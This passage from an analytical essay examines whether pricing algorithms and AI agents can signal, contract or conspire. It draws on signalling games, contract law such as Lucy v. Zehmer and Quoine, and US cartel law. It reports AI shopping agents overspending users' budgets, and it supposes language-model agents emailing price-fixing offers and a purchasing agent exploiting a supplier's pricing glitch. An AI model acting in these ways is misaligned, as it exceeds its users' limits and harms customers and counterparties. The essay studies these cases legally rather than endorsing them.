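Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that this process leads to perfect signalling, in the sense that the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability 1. If the urns start equal, the two codes are equally likely to emerge. The players don't get stuck in pooling because small departures from it tend to grow. Once the sexton shows one lantern slightly more often for sea than for land, the colonists do slightly better by treating it as a sign of the sea, which in turn rewards him for using it that way.

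The players don't need to know that there is a code to find. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that they may not even realise they are in a communication game. The same is true of a pricing agent that has no information about its rival except past prices. But the proof doesn't automatically extend to Q-learning. A Q-learning agent also learns from the results of its past choices, but it usually picks the option with the highest estimated value, whereas in the urn model each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its past success.

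### Imperfect codes

With more than two states, the same learners often end up with a code that only partly works. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran simulations of a million rounds each, with as many signals as states. The players failed to approach a perfect code in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

These failures are partial pooling equilibria. In the three-state game, the sender uses two of the signals interchangeably for one state and the remaining signal for both of the others. The receiver has to guess between those two states, so about two thirds of rounds succeed. Neither player can do better by changing alone. Hu and colleagues proved that learning in these larger games improves the players' chances on average and that their success rate eventually converges, but that the players can settle on an imperfect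 code.

Several conditions affect how often this happens:

- **How likely each state is.** Skyrms calls unequal probabilities "bad news". When one of three states occurred 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none of Barrett's 100 runs produced a perfect code.
- **Spare signals.** With three states, a fourth signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5% in one set of runs.
- **Penalties for failure.** With four states, removing a ball after each failure raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%. Removing two balls was too harsh, and the share fell to 76%.

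Real markets have many possible conditions, some much more common than others, so any code that pricing agents developed by this kind of learning would probably be ambiguous. It could still be useful to them, since all of Barrett's runs with equally likely states and as many signals as states did better than chance.

### How much information a signal carries

A code can be more or less reliable, so it helps to have a measure of how much a signal conveys. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it shifts probabilities, using a formula from the mathematician Solomon Kullback. For each state, take the probability of the state given the signal, and divide it by the probability of the state beforehand. Take the logarithm of the result to base 2. Then average these logarithms over the states, weighted by their probabilities given the signal:

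information = sum over states of P(state given signal) × log₂[P(state given signal) / P(state)]

Suppose the sexton shows two lanterns for 90% of sea attacks and 10% of land attacks. Both kinds of attack are equally likely, so seeing two lanterns raises the probability of a sea attack from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of a land attack from 0.5 to 0.1. The information in the signal is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits.

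If he showed two lanterns for every sea attack and never for a land attack, the signal would carry log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. A signal that is right nine times out of ten carries only a little more than half as much information as a perfect one.

The measure also applies while the players are still learning. In the worked example, one lantern carries no information at the start, about 0.015 bits after the first success and about 0.08 bits after the second. On this view, two agents need not begin to communicate at any particular moment.

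A signal can also carry information about what the receiver will do. If the colonists always prepare for a land attack, the lanterns may carry a lot of information about the British but none about the colonists' response. Both kinds of information can be at their maximum while every round fails, if the colonists always do the opposite of what they should. Skyrms says that in this case information has not been successfully transmitted.

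The formula has another limitation, which matters for prices. *Signals that make a difference* argues that the formula measures the information a signal carries but not whether information flows from one place to another, which depends on causes. Suppose two shops share a supplier, and one updates its prices in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The first shop's prices carry information about what the second will charge, even if the second shop never looks at them.

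### Signals that exist because of their effects

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains meaning by asking why a sign stays in use. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals have hearts. Similarly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the "proper function" of a word or grammatical form is whatever explains why people keep producing and responding to it. People keep using the word "dog" because it draws attention to facts about dogs, and they keep using the imperative because listeners comply often enough to make it worthwhile.

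A sign can have a proper function that it fails to perform. An order is still an order if the listener disobeys, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Under the information measure, however, a signal that often misleads carries less information.

Biologists use a related idea to define signals between animals. On the definition that John Maynard Smith and David Harper gave in *Animal Signals* (2003), an act or a bodily structure is a signal if:

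1. it changes the behaviour of other organisms;
2. it evolved because of that effect;
3. it works because the receiver's response has also evolved.

The second condition distinguishes signals from cues. A mosquito finds people partly by following the carbon dioxide they breathe out. The carbon dioxide is informative, and the mosquito has evolved to respond to it, but it is a cue because people don't breathe out to attract mosquitoes. The third condition distinguishes signals from force. A stag can drive off a rival by shoving him or by roaring. The shove would move the rival whatever responses he had evolved, but the roar works only because stags have evolved to respond to roars.

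Training can select behaviour too. Suppose one seller's system restarts every night, which makes its price jump briefly. The seller usually raises its prices the next morning, and a rival's program learns to raise its own prices after a jump. At this stage the jump is a cue, since it would happen whether or not the rival responded. Now suppose the first seller's program can also make the price jump itself, and learns to do so because the rival's response increases its profit. The jump is now a signal, because reward sustains it through the rival's reaction, and the rival learned that reaction because it was profitable too. Biologists think many animal signals developed from cues in a similar way.

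Observing a behaviour on a given night is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a signal. The same jump in price could be a side effect of a restart or the result of two agents adapting to each other.

### Do these accounts count too much?

Bacteria release chemicals that other bacteria use to detect how many of them are nearby, and Skyrms counts this as signalling. A critic might object that this isn't communication, because bacteria don't understand anything and have nothing they want to get across. Skyrms sees the breadth of his account as an advantage, because it covers signalling in creatures with no plausible mental life. It also allows for people's intentions, since the "state" that a sender observes can be what the sender wants to communicate.

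Thermostats are a harder case. When a room gets cold, a thermostat switches on the boiler. The switch carries information about the temperature, and the boiler responds correctly, so if information were enough, the thermostat would be communicating with the boiler. A defender of the selection account can reply that neither device acquired its behaviour through the other's responses, because an engineer wired them together. But a critic could point out that manufacturers keep making thermostats because boilers respond to them.

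Defenders can treat the thermostat as a borderline case whose function comes from its designers. *Convention for One* also appeals to borderline cases. It argues that a person can have conventions with herself, such as tipping over a medicine bottle to show that she has taken her pill. One worry is that every habit would then be a convention, and the paper replies that convention is a vague category with clear and borderline cases.

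How much this vagueness matters depends on what we conclude from calling a signal communication. It would be absurd to treat a thermostat as having made a commitment, but an agent can communicate without making one. A broad definition can therefore be useful for studying how agents influence each other, even though it does little to establish what they owe each other.

These accounts can also count too few signals as communication. Because they depend on regular use or past selection, they have trouble with a signal used for the first time, such as the aspirin bottle, which Grice's account handles easily.

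### The four scenes, without asking what the agents intend

**Scene A** is the hardest to classify. If the agents had expectations, preferences and common knowledge, their high prices might be a convention in Lewis's sense, like the tacit understanding among his oligopolists. But a convention about what to charge is different from a convention about what a price means. In the signalling game, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, whereas in the standard Q-learning set-up both agents see the same past prices and nothing else about the market is hidden from either. At most, an agent could use its rival's price to help predict what the rival will do next.

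Under the selection account, it is reasonable to call a price a signal only to the extent that the rival's learned response, and not the direct effect on sales, explains why the agent keeps charging it. Suppose an agent keeps its price high because its rival has learned to answer a price cut with another cut. The biologists' three conditions seem to hold, since the high price persists partly because of its effect on the rival, and the rival has learned its response. But prices also affect profits directly. A high price earns more on each sale, and a price cut takes customers away from the rival, much as a shove moves a stag. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concluded that the rival's learned response did not explain the high prices in their experiments. Prices in Scene A are therefore cues by default, and showing that any of them are signals takes evidence about how the agents learned.

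**Scene B** is much closer to the signalling game. The leader "knows" whether it is about to raise its price for the day, in the minimal sense that its next move depends on it. It can signal by briefly moving its price at three in the morning or by doing nothing. The follower then raises its price or leaves it alone. Since the night-time move hardly affects sales, only the follower's response is likely to make it worth repeating. The choice of signal is arbitrary in the way Lewis describes, because a move at four would have worked just as well.

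On Skyrms's account and on the selection account, Scene B is therefore communication if each agent learned its part because of the other's behaviour. If the leader's move is only a glitch that the follower has learned to read, it is a cue. Lewis's account also requires expectations and common knowledge. Two habits that fit together are enough for Skyrms, but Grice's account gave a different result for a leader that merely exploits the follower's habit.

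Unlike the sexton and the colonists, sellers also have conflicting interests. The leader could make its night-time move, keep its price low and take the follower's customers. If it did this often, the move would carry less information and the follower would learn to ignore it, so the code can last only if following it is usually profitable.

In **Scene C**, the agents use words that already have functions. People have kept using the language of offers because readers respond to it, and language models learned to produce that language from human text. On Millikan's account, an emailed offer to hold a price plausibly keeps the function of an offer, whatever is going on inside the model. But if an agent undercuts just as often after promising to hold its price as it does otherwise, the promise carries no information about what it will charge, however clearly it is worded. Even a clear and reliable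 email does not create an agreement by itself.

In **Scene D**, each seller's price may predict the other's very well, because the same program sets both. But neither price affects the other, so on the selection account the sellers aren't signalling to each other. They could still have a convention in Lewis's sense about which program to use. Each would have to prefer this program if the other uses it, and expect the other to use it, and all this would have to be common knowledge between them. There would also have to be another program that could have served them about as well. If each seller thinks the program is the best on the market and would use it whatever the other did, they have no convention.

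## Contract law: what a reasonable observer would conclude

When parties dispute whether they made an agreement, a court can't observe what they intended at the time, so it considers what each party's words and conduct would have led a reasonable person in the other's position to believe. Lawyers call this the objective test. Under it, a court can find an agreement between people whose intentions never matched, or between companies whose computers handled the entire transaction.

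### A sale made as a joke

A contract usually forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US contract law, defines both by what people show each other. A person makes an offer by showing willingness to make a bargain, in a way that gives the other person good reason to think that accepting will conclude it. The other person accepts by showing assent to the offer's terms. Either can do this through conduct. Each side must also normally give or promise something in return. A price in a shop window is usually not an offer, since it only invites customers to make one.

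The standard US example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. Over drinks at a restaurant, W. O. Lucy offered A. H. Zehmer $50,000 for a 471.6-acre farm. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. Zehmer later said that he had been joking, and that he hadn't realised Lucy was serious until Lucy pocketed the paper and tried to give him $5 to bind the bargain. Lucy hired a lawyer to check the title and wrote that he was ready to complete the purchase.

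The trial court sided with Zehmer, but the appeal court sided with Lucy. It found that Lucy had believed the sale was serious and that the evidence justified his belief. Zehmer's unspoken intention made no difference. Lawyers used to say that a contract required a "meeting of the minds", but, as Open Casebook's *Lucy v. Zehmer* explains, modern practice tends to look at what the parties communicated or made visible.

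This rule puts the risk of a misunderstanding on the person who could most easily have prevented it, in this case Zehmer, who could have told Lucy he was joking. If a secret reservation could undo a signed agreement, nobody could safely act on a signed agreement. Gilbert's account of agreement fits this rule better than Bratman's, under which Zehmer's secret reservation would have mattered.

The objective test still takes some account of a person's state of mind. Under the Restatement, conduct counts as assent only if the person means to engage in it and knows, or has reason to know, that the other party may take it as assent. Zehmer meant to write and sign the paper, and he had reason to know how Lucy would take it.

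### When private knowledge still counts

If Lucy had known Zehmer was joking, he couldn't have enforced the sale. The objective test protects people who reasonably rely on appearances, and someone who knows the truth isn't relying on them.

Courts apply this exception narrowly, to mistakes about a contract's terms and not to mistakes about its circumstances. In the English case of Smith v Hughes (1871), which the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses at length, a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after seeing a sample. The trainer wanted old oats, but these were new. If the farmer knew only that the trainer thought the oats were old, the sale was binding. But if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the farmer was *promising* old oats, the farmer couldn't enforce the sale.

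In Singapore, a contract is void if one party knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court may also set a contract aside if a party did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and it would be unconscionable to insist on the bargain. English authorities doubt that courts have this second power.

### Contracts that no person has read

Most US states have long allowed computers to make contracts for the people who use them. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under section 14 of the act, which Massachusetts has enacted (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*), the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the resulting terms. For example, a carmaker's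 computer might order parts and a supplier's computer might confirm the order.

The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. They regarded an electronic agent as a tool and thought that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that could learn from experience and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

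The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. It covers programs whose output can't be predicted in a particular case. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the text avoids the word "autonomous" so as not to imply that such programs have a will of their own.

Article 7 of the model law attributes a program's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the program to perform it. Who that is depends on factors such as who deployed the program, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the program was doing, and can't disown an action just because it was unexpected. Attribution identifies only whose action it was, and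 other rules determine the consequences, including any liability.

Article 8, which is optional, gives some protection against surprises. The other party can't rely on a program's action if:

- the person using the program could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person didn't expect it.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a study in which AI agents searched online for the best price on a mobile phone. About 10% of the time, they paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget. Under article 7, such a purchase still counts as the user's. Under article 8, a seller who didn't know the budget could usually rely on the purchase. But the agents in the study routinely told the seller the budget, and a seller who knew it would have reason to know that the user didn't expect the agent to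 exceed it. The user would still have to show that the overspending was not reasonably foreseeable, which is harder if agents are known to overspend this often.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine* tested these principles on trades between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a firm that traded on it. The trouble developed in three steps:

1. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the standing orders on its exchange. That program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange gradually ran short of orders.
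2. B2C2's software normally based its prices on orders already on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when there were too few orders. It now offered ether at about that price.
3. Two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. Quoine's system calculated that they might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

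The programs made 13 trades, in which B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether. At the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The judges agreed that the programs had formed contracts, although nobody had known about the trades in advance. Quoine argued that the contracts should not stand because the two traders had believed they would be buying at roughly the market price, and B2C2 knew or should have known of their mistake. A majority of four judges rejected this argument. The programs had worked as instructed, and the majority held that the traders were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the contracts.

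The majority also considered what would follow if the mistake had been of the right kind. The court would then need to know whether B2C2 had been aware of it, but no person at B2C2 was involved when the trades took place. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or ought to have known when he set the fallback price that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so B2C2 won on this point too.

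The majority added that knowledge acquired later could count, up to the moment the contract formed. Otherwise a firm could discover that its program was profiting from other people's mistakes and simply leave it running.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. He thought any such trader would have seen a fundamental error, and Boonen himself had reacted to the trades by emailing Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought Quoine should be able to undo the trades because nobody suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He objected that the majority's test required Boonen to have known in advance that *every* trade at the fallback price would be a mistake.

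The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a chance to review the results, so a court should not add that chance for them. The majority's approach makes trades more certain, but it lets a firm keep an absurd windfall if nobody foresaw it. Mance's test prevents the windfall but makes completed trades easier to challenge.

### Conduct that nobody wrote

The majority confined its method to what it called deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and can't develop their own responses to changing conditions. A program can have the first feature without the second. Once a Q-learning agent has stopped training and experimenting, it will always charge the same price in the same situation, but it developed that response itself. If the agent has learned to punish price cuts, nobody wrote that response, so it makes little sense to ask why the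 programmer wrote it.

With language-model agents, it also isn't obvious whose knowledge should count. One company may train the model, another may build the agent, and a third may tell it what to sell. Perhaps none of them foresaw what the agent would do.

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent learns that a supplier's software quotes far too little just after a restart, and begins placing its orders then, without anybody at the firm noticing. On the majority's approach, the firm probably has no knowledge of the mistake. If an employee later spots the pattern and leaves the agent running, that knowledge should count. This part of the approach works well for learning agents because it depends on what people know about the agent's behaviour, not on how the behaviour arose. Mance's test and article 8 could each help the supplier even before anybody noticed the pattern.

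The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further, especially for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for establishing a person's state of mind when a program acts for them. One suggestion was to look at the program's design and the circumstances in which the person deployed it, but the drafters left the matter to judges. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, warns that cases of mistake are particularly difficult when a court must attribute knowledge to the user of an autonomous system.

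In 2025 and 2026, law-reform bodies mostly built on existing rules. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. A working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, would add standard terms for businesses, but the institute has not yet adopted it. The Commonwealth has published a model law to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The UK's Law Commission published a discussion paper in July 2025 on where AI may challenge legal doctrines, but it proposed no reforms, according to Hill Dickinson's *Regulating artificial intelligence*. In the US, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts uniform state laws, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees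 (Feb 2026)* (2026), none of them on contracts made by AI.

Commentators disagree about whether existing contract law is adequate for autonomous agents. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that it is flexible enough to deal with AI-formed contracts and unexpected outputs. Vaughn reports in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* that the American Arbitration Association thinks contract and agency law are poorly equipped for such agents. Zhai's view is persuasive on whether a contract forms, which section 14 already settles for most of the US, but less persuasive on knowledge, since the judges in *Quoine* disagreed about that even though a person had written all of the program's responses.

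### Should the same test decide who conspired?

Holding Zehmer to his signature protected Lucy, who had relied on it. A critic could object that a test designed to protect reliance should not decide whether two sellers conspired. Price-fixing harms customers, who couldn't have relied on the sellers' messages because they never saw them, and courts don't want to protect one price-fixer's reliance on another. A conspirator may also go to prison, whereas Zehmer only had to sell his farm for $50,000. If a hotel owner jokes at a trade dinner that everyone should charge $300, and a rival takes him seriously and says "Done", it might be fair to make the joker pay for the misunderstanding, but it seems wrong to call him a conspirator.

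One reply is that a cartel also relies on a promise's outward meaning. If the rival reasonably believes the hotel owner, she may raise her prices just as she would if he were serious, and her guests will pay just as much. Other areas of law also use objective standards. In defending his test in *Quoine*, Mance pointed out that English courts judge dishonesty objectively in both civil and criminal cases. But they first establish what the defendant actually knew, so this comparison doesn't support ignoring people's knowledge altogether.

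The objective test is therefore a reasonable way to decide what an exchange of messages amounted to. The test alone can't show that anyone deserves punishment, and conspiracy law separately defines the commitment that rivals must share.

### What the sellers appear to have promised

Courts won't enforce a price-fixing contract. But we can still ask whether the conduct in each scene would amount to offer and acceptance if the bargain were lawful.

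Scene C is the easiest case. If the second agent replies "Yes" to the emailed offer, a reasonable seller would conclude that there was a deal. It doesn't matter that no person read the emails, or whether the models meant anything by them. If the agent replied "Yes" while planning to undercut, its owner would still be treated as having agreed, as Zehmer was.

Suppose instead that the second agent doesn't reply. Silence rarely counts as acceptance, and an unchanged price is what we would expect if the agent had ignored the email. If the agent promptly moved its price to a figure the email proposed, that would look much more like acceptance.

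A seller in Scene C might still have a defence under a rule like article 8. Because price-fixing is usually illegal, the rival perhaps should have known that the seller didn't expect its agent to propose it. This defence would be weaker if the seller had seen its agent make such offers before.

There is no agreement in Scene A. The sellers address their prices to customers, and a rival who sees a high price has no reason to think the seller has promised to keep it high. The rival may have learned that a price cut will provoke another, but being able to predict the seller's response does not mean the seller has promised it. Article 7 would make each price the seller's own act without turning it into an offer.

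Scene B would not normally be an agreement either. A price that changes for a minute at three in the morning looks like an error, and it doesn't specify what each seller is supposed to charge or for how long. But if the same move had come before a joint price rise every day for months, someone who had seen both sellers' records might reasonably read the move as a proposal and the rise as acceptance. Under the Restatement, each seller would also need at least a reason to know that the other might understand its conduct this way. A seller that has noticed the pattern and left the software running probably has such a reason, but one that has no idea what its software does at night may not.

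In Scene D, each seller has a contract with the software firm, but normally neither has shown the other any willingness to be bound. However, people can sometimes make a contract with each other by agreeing to the same rules. In the British case of Clarke v Dunraven (1897), each yacht owner in a regatta had promised the organising club to follow its rules. When one yacht sank another, the House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with each other to pay for damage as the rules required. Two sellers might be in a similar position if each accepted terms that required every user of the program to charge its recommended price, and knew that the other had to accept them too. If each had simply bought a pricing tool whose recommendations it was free to ignore, they would have no agreement with each other.

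## Conspiracy and cartel law: a shared commitment, inferred from conduct

People who fix prices don't expect a court to enforce their bargain, and they usually try to leave no record of it. Cartel law therefore needs its own account of agreement. The account has to define the commitment that rivals may not make and explain how courts can infer it from what the rivals did. In the US, both parts come largely from the law of criminal conspiracy.

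### Agreeing as a crime

A criminal conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. The agreement is the criminal act, so people can be guilty of conspiring to rob a bank even if the police arrest them before they reach it. Many US statutes also require an overt act, which is a step towards the crime by any of the conspirators, such as hiring a getaway car.

The mental element requires each conspirator to intend to agree and to intend that the group carry out the crime. A locksmith who sells tools to a burglar doesn't normally become a conspirator just by guessing what the tools are for.

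Conspirators rarely write anything down, so juries usually have to infer the agreement from conduct. Slight evidence can be enough. *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (William Page, 2017) cites a case in which a man attended a meeting about transporting drugs and nodded during the discussion. An appeal court upheld his conviction, though it called the evidence "barely" sufficient.

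Courts and legislatures disagree about cases in which only one person is sincere. Suppose Nina asks Paul to help her burgle a warehouse, and Paul, an undercover police officer, pretends to agree. Under the traditional rule, which US federal courts follow, a conspiracy needs at least two people who really agree, so Nina hasn't conspired with anyone. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislation, requires only that the defendant agreed. In states that follow it, Nina is guilty. Supporters of the traditional rule say that the law punishes conspiracy because groups are more dangerous than individuals, and Nina had no real accomplice. Supporters of the newer rule reply that she was as willing to commit the crime as she would have been with a real accomplice, and that happening to choose a police officer shouldn't protect her.

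Paul isn't guilty under either rule, because he never intended the burglary. But contract law would have bound him to his "yes" if the bargain had been lawful and Nina had reasonably believed him.

A price-fixing conspiracy requires no overt act. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the US Supreme Court said that an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if the rivals never carry it out. In other respects, a cartel case can look much like any other conspiracy case. Open Casebook's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* uses a famous cartel case to teach criminal law, and students have to identify the target crime, the conspirators and the terms of their agreement.

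### What US courts have accepted as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against cartels, prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. According to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, each of these words requires an agreement between at least two independent actors. The agreement doesn't have to be one that contract law would recognise. As *What Constitutes a Conspiracy?* explains, it need not be formal, written or even express.

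The Act doesn't define agreement any further. In *Communication and Concerted Action*, Page (2007) suggests that the Act's drafters saw no need to. Many cartels of the time had written charters and committees to enforce them, and few legislators would have believed that firms could coordinate prices without a detailed agreement. The Supreme Court later had to deal with less obvious cases.

In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a representative of two Texas cinema chains wrote to the major film distributors, asking them to make cinemas that showed films after their first run charge more for tickets and stop showing double features. His letter listed all the distributors as recipients. They largely gave one chain what it wanted and all turned the other down.

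No witness described any discussion among the distributors, but the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had conspired. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal, and each had a strong motive to act only if the others did. The distributors called local managers to testify that there was no agreement, but did not call the executives who had authority to make one. The Court inferred that those executives' testimony would have been damaging.

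The Court also reasoned that, even without a direct agreement among the distributors, it was enough that each knew of an invitation to act together and then took part. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the cinema chain as the hub, the distributors as the spokes, and the agreement among the distributors as the rim. More recently, courts have considered whether hotels that use the same pricing software fit this pattern.

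The Court went further in *American Tobacco* (1946), where the big cigarette makers had changed their prices in step, in ways that neither costs nor demand seemed to justify. It said that a jury could find a conspiracy if the evidence showed "a unity of purpose", a common understanding or "a meeting of minds", and that a course of dealing could prove this as well as words could. It is unclear whether the Court thought the matching prices *were* the agreement or were only good evidence of an undisclosed conversation. Many scholars at the time took it to mean the former.

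In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the Court held that matching conduct does not automatically prove a conspiracy. A cinema owner had sued several distributors after they all refused to supply the cinema with first-run films. The distributors argued that the cinema's location made it a poor choice for new films, which would have given each of them a reason to refuse regardless of what the others did. The Court wrote that "conscious parallelism" had "not yet read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely", so the plaintiff still had to prove that the distributors had agreed.

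*Monsanto* (1984) concerned a herbicide maker that had dropped a distributor known for discounting. The Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and this evidence had to tend to exclude the possibility that the firms had acted independently. Two years later, in *Matsushita*, it applied the same standard to rivals. The word "commitment" recalls Gilbert's view that parties to an agreement are bound to each other, but the Court didn't say how a commitment differs from a confident expectation.

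In *Brooke Group* (1993), another cigarette case, the Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". It doubted that firms could manage it easily, because without an agreement they had to rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". It compared the process to a minuet that even a disciplined group of firms would struggle to perform. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that dancers with 40 or 50 years' practice could predict whether their favourite partners would follow.

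In the leading modern case, *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of each other's territories. Justice David Souter, whose opinion ended the suit, wrote that each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers and might have stayed in its own territory because it expected its neighbours to do the same. Parallel conduct was as consistent with these explanations as with a conspiracy, so the customers needed to allege facts that pointed to an agreement.

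*Twombly* is puzzling because the Court said an agreement could be "tacit or express" but also said that tacit collusion is lawful. One federal judge, Cecilia Altonaga, concluded that the Court had included the word "tacit" by mistake. Other courts think there is a kind of unspoken agreement that goes beyond matching prices, although few have tried to define it.

### Why rivals may match each other's prices

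Courts allow tacit collusion mainly because they can't see how to forbid it, not because they think it is good for customers. In an example from the economists Dennis Carlton, Robert Gertner and Andrew Rosenfield, two petrol stations face each other across a junction in a small town, and each posts its prices on a large sign. Either station will match the other's price cut within minutes, so neither gains by cutting. If one raises its price, the other can see that the first will soon lower it again unless they both charge more. Both may end up charging what a single owner would charge, though their owners have never spoken.

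To stop this, a court would have to tell each owner to set prices without considering what the other will do. The lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that no sensible order could require that. A court could make the owners take down their signs, but drivers use the signs too. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion* quotes Judge Richard Posner, who distinguished a ban on agreements not to compete from an order to compete. Posner had argued for decades that the law should sometimes treat tacit collusion as an agreement, but by 2014 he thought he had underestimated Turner's doubts. Some scholars still want to drop the agreement test.

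US lawyers use the term "conscious parallelism" for rivals knowingly matching each other without an agreement. To win, a plaintiff needs further evidence, known as a plus factor. According to Page, matching prices are consistent with both independent and joint action, so the plaintiff has to find evidence that is consistent with joint action but not with independent action. Otherwise, the judge will normally dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

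Courts have named many plus factors. One common list has three:

- the firms had a motive to fix prices;
- they acted against their own interests;
- there is evidence of a traditional conspiracy, in which they exchanged assurances.

The first two factors often fail to separate agreement from tacit coordination. A seller that passes up a chance to undercut its rival seems to make a sacrifice, but it may only be avoiding a price war. Petrol stations that match each other's price increases may do so for the same reason. Courts therefore tend to give most weight to the third factor, especially evidence of secret contacts between people with authority over prices.

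Conduct is occasionally suspicious enough to suggest such contacts. In a case about chemical suppliers that bid for municipal contracts in the American South, prices rose while the same suppliers won the same contracts year after year. The appeal court thought price leadership might explain the high prices, but it called the odds of keeping that distribution of contracts "minuscule" unless the companies were communicating.

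### Communication as the dividing line

Phrases such as "meeting of minds" don't tell a jury how to distinguish a cartel from two petrol stations. If one owner raises the price expecting the other to follow, and the other does so expecting the first to keep it there, their minds have arguably met. Page proposes that joint action should require communication among rivals. He builds on the work of the philosopher Oliver Black, who ranks the ways in which two firms' actions can be connected:

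1. Each acts without regard to the other.
2. Each acts while believing that the other is acting in a certain way.
3. Each also relies on the other to act that way.
4. They have the same goal as well.
5. Each knows that all this is true.
6. They know it partly because they have communicated their reliance and their goals to each other.

Only the sixth is joint action of the kind cartel law should forbid. The petrol station owners might reach the fifth by watching each other's signs. They would reach the sixth if they spoke by phone, each said that he would add ten cents tomorrow and was relying on the other to do the same, and both then did.

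Black's idea of communication is close to Grice's. A firm must intend its rival to believe that the firm is relying on it, and to believe this partly because the rival recognises that intention. The attempt must also succeed.

Page argues that talking helps the owners keep prices high in practice, while accepting the economic theory that the phone call shouldn't matter. In that theory, the owners can't enforce what they say, each has a reason to lie, and they could reach the same prices in silence. But most economists think that firms in complicated real markets usually need to communicate before they can keep prices high, and people in experiments cooperate more when they can exchange promises. A court can also order the owners to stop phoning each other, which is much easier than ordering them to ignore each other's signs.

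This practical argument is weaker for software. If programs can coordinate in markets where people would have to talk, a rule against talking will miss more of the harm. Xiong and Crowe, in *Revisiting the notion of agreement in Australian cartel law*, point out that firms in traditional markets can rarely sustain tacit collusion, except in cases such as transparent markets with two sellers. They argue that pricing algorithms make markets more transparent and retaliation quicker.

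In his later article, Page uses communication to solve the puzzle in *Twombly*. Rivals make an express agreement when they exchange assurances, and a tacit one when they tell each other what they intend, without promising anything, and then act accordingly. Their conduct takes the place of acceptance. His main example is *United States v. Foley*, in which several estate agents met privately and discussed the need for higher commissions. Each said or indicated that he meant to raise his own. None promised to, but they acted on what they had said, and an appeal court upheld their criminal convictions.

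How much a communication proves depends on who receives it and what it is about. The table shows the general pattern Page finds in the US cases.

| | About present prices | About future prices |
|---|---|---|
| Private, among rivals | Weaker evidence of price-fixing, but regular exchanges may show an agreement to share information | The strongest evidence of an agreement |
| Public | Almost always lawful | Usually lawful, unless the information is useful only to rivals |

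An agreement to share information is distinct from an agreement on prices. In *Container* (1969), box makers regularly told each other their latest prices on request, each expecting the same in return. The Supreme Court held that this was an agreement to exchange information, and a majority found it unlawful because it had stabilised prices. In a case against Detroit hospitals that had shared details of nurses' pay, a judge found too little evidence that the hospitals had agreed on what to pay, since their decisions varied widely, but allowed a claim that the exchange itself had held wages down.

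### Public prices that carry private messages

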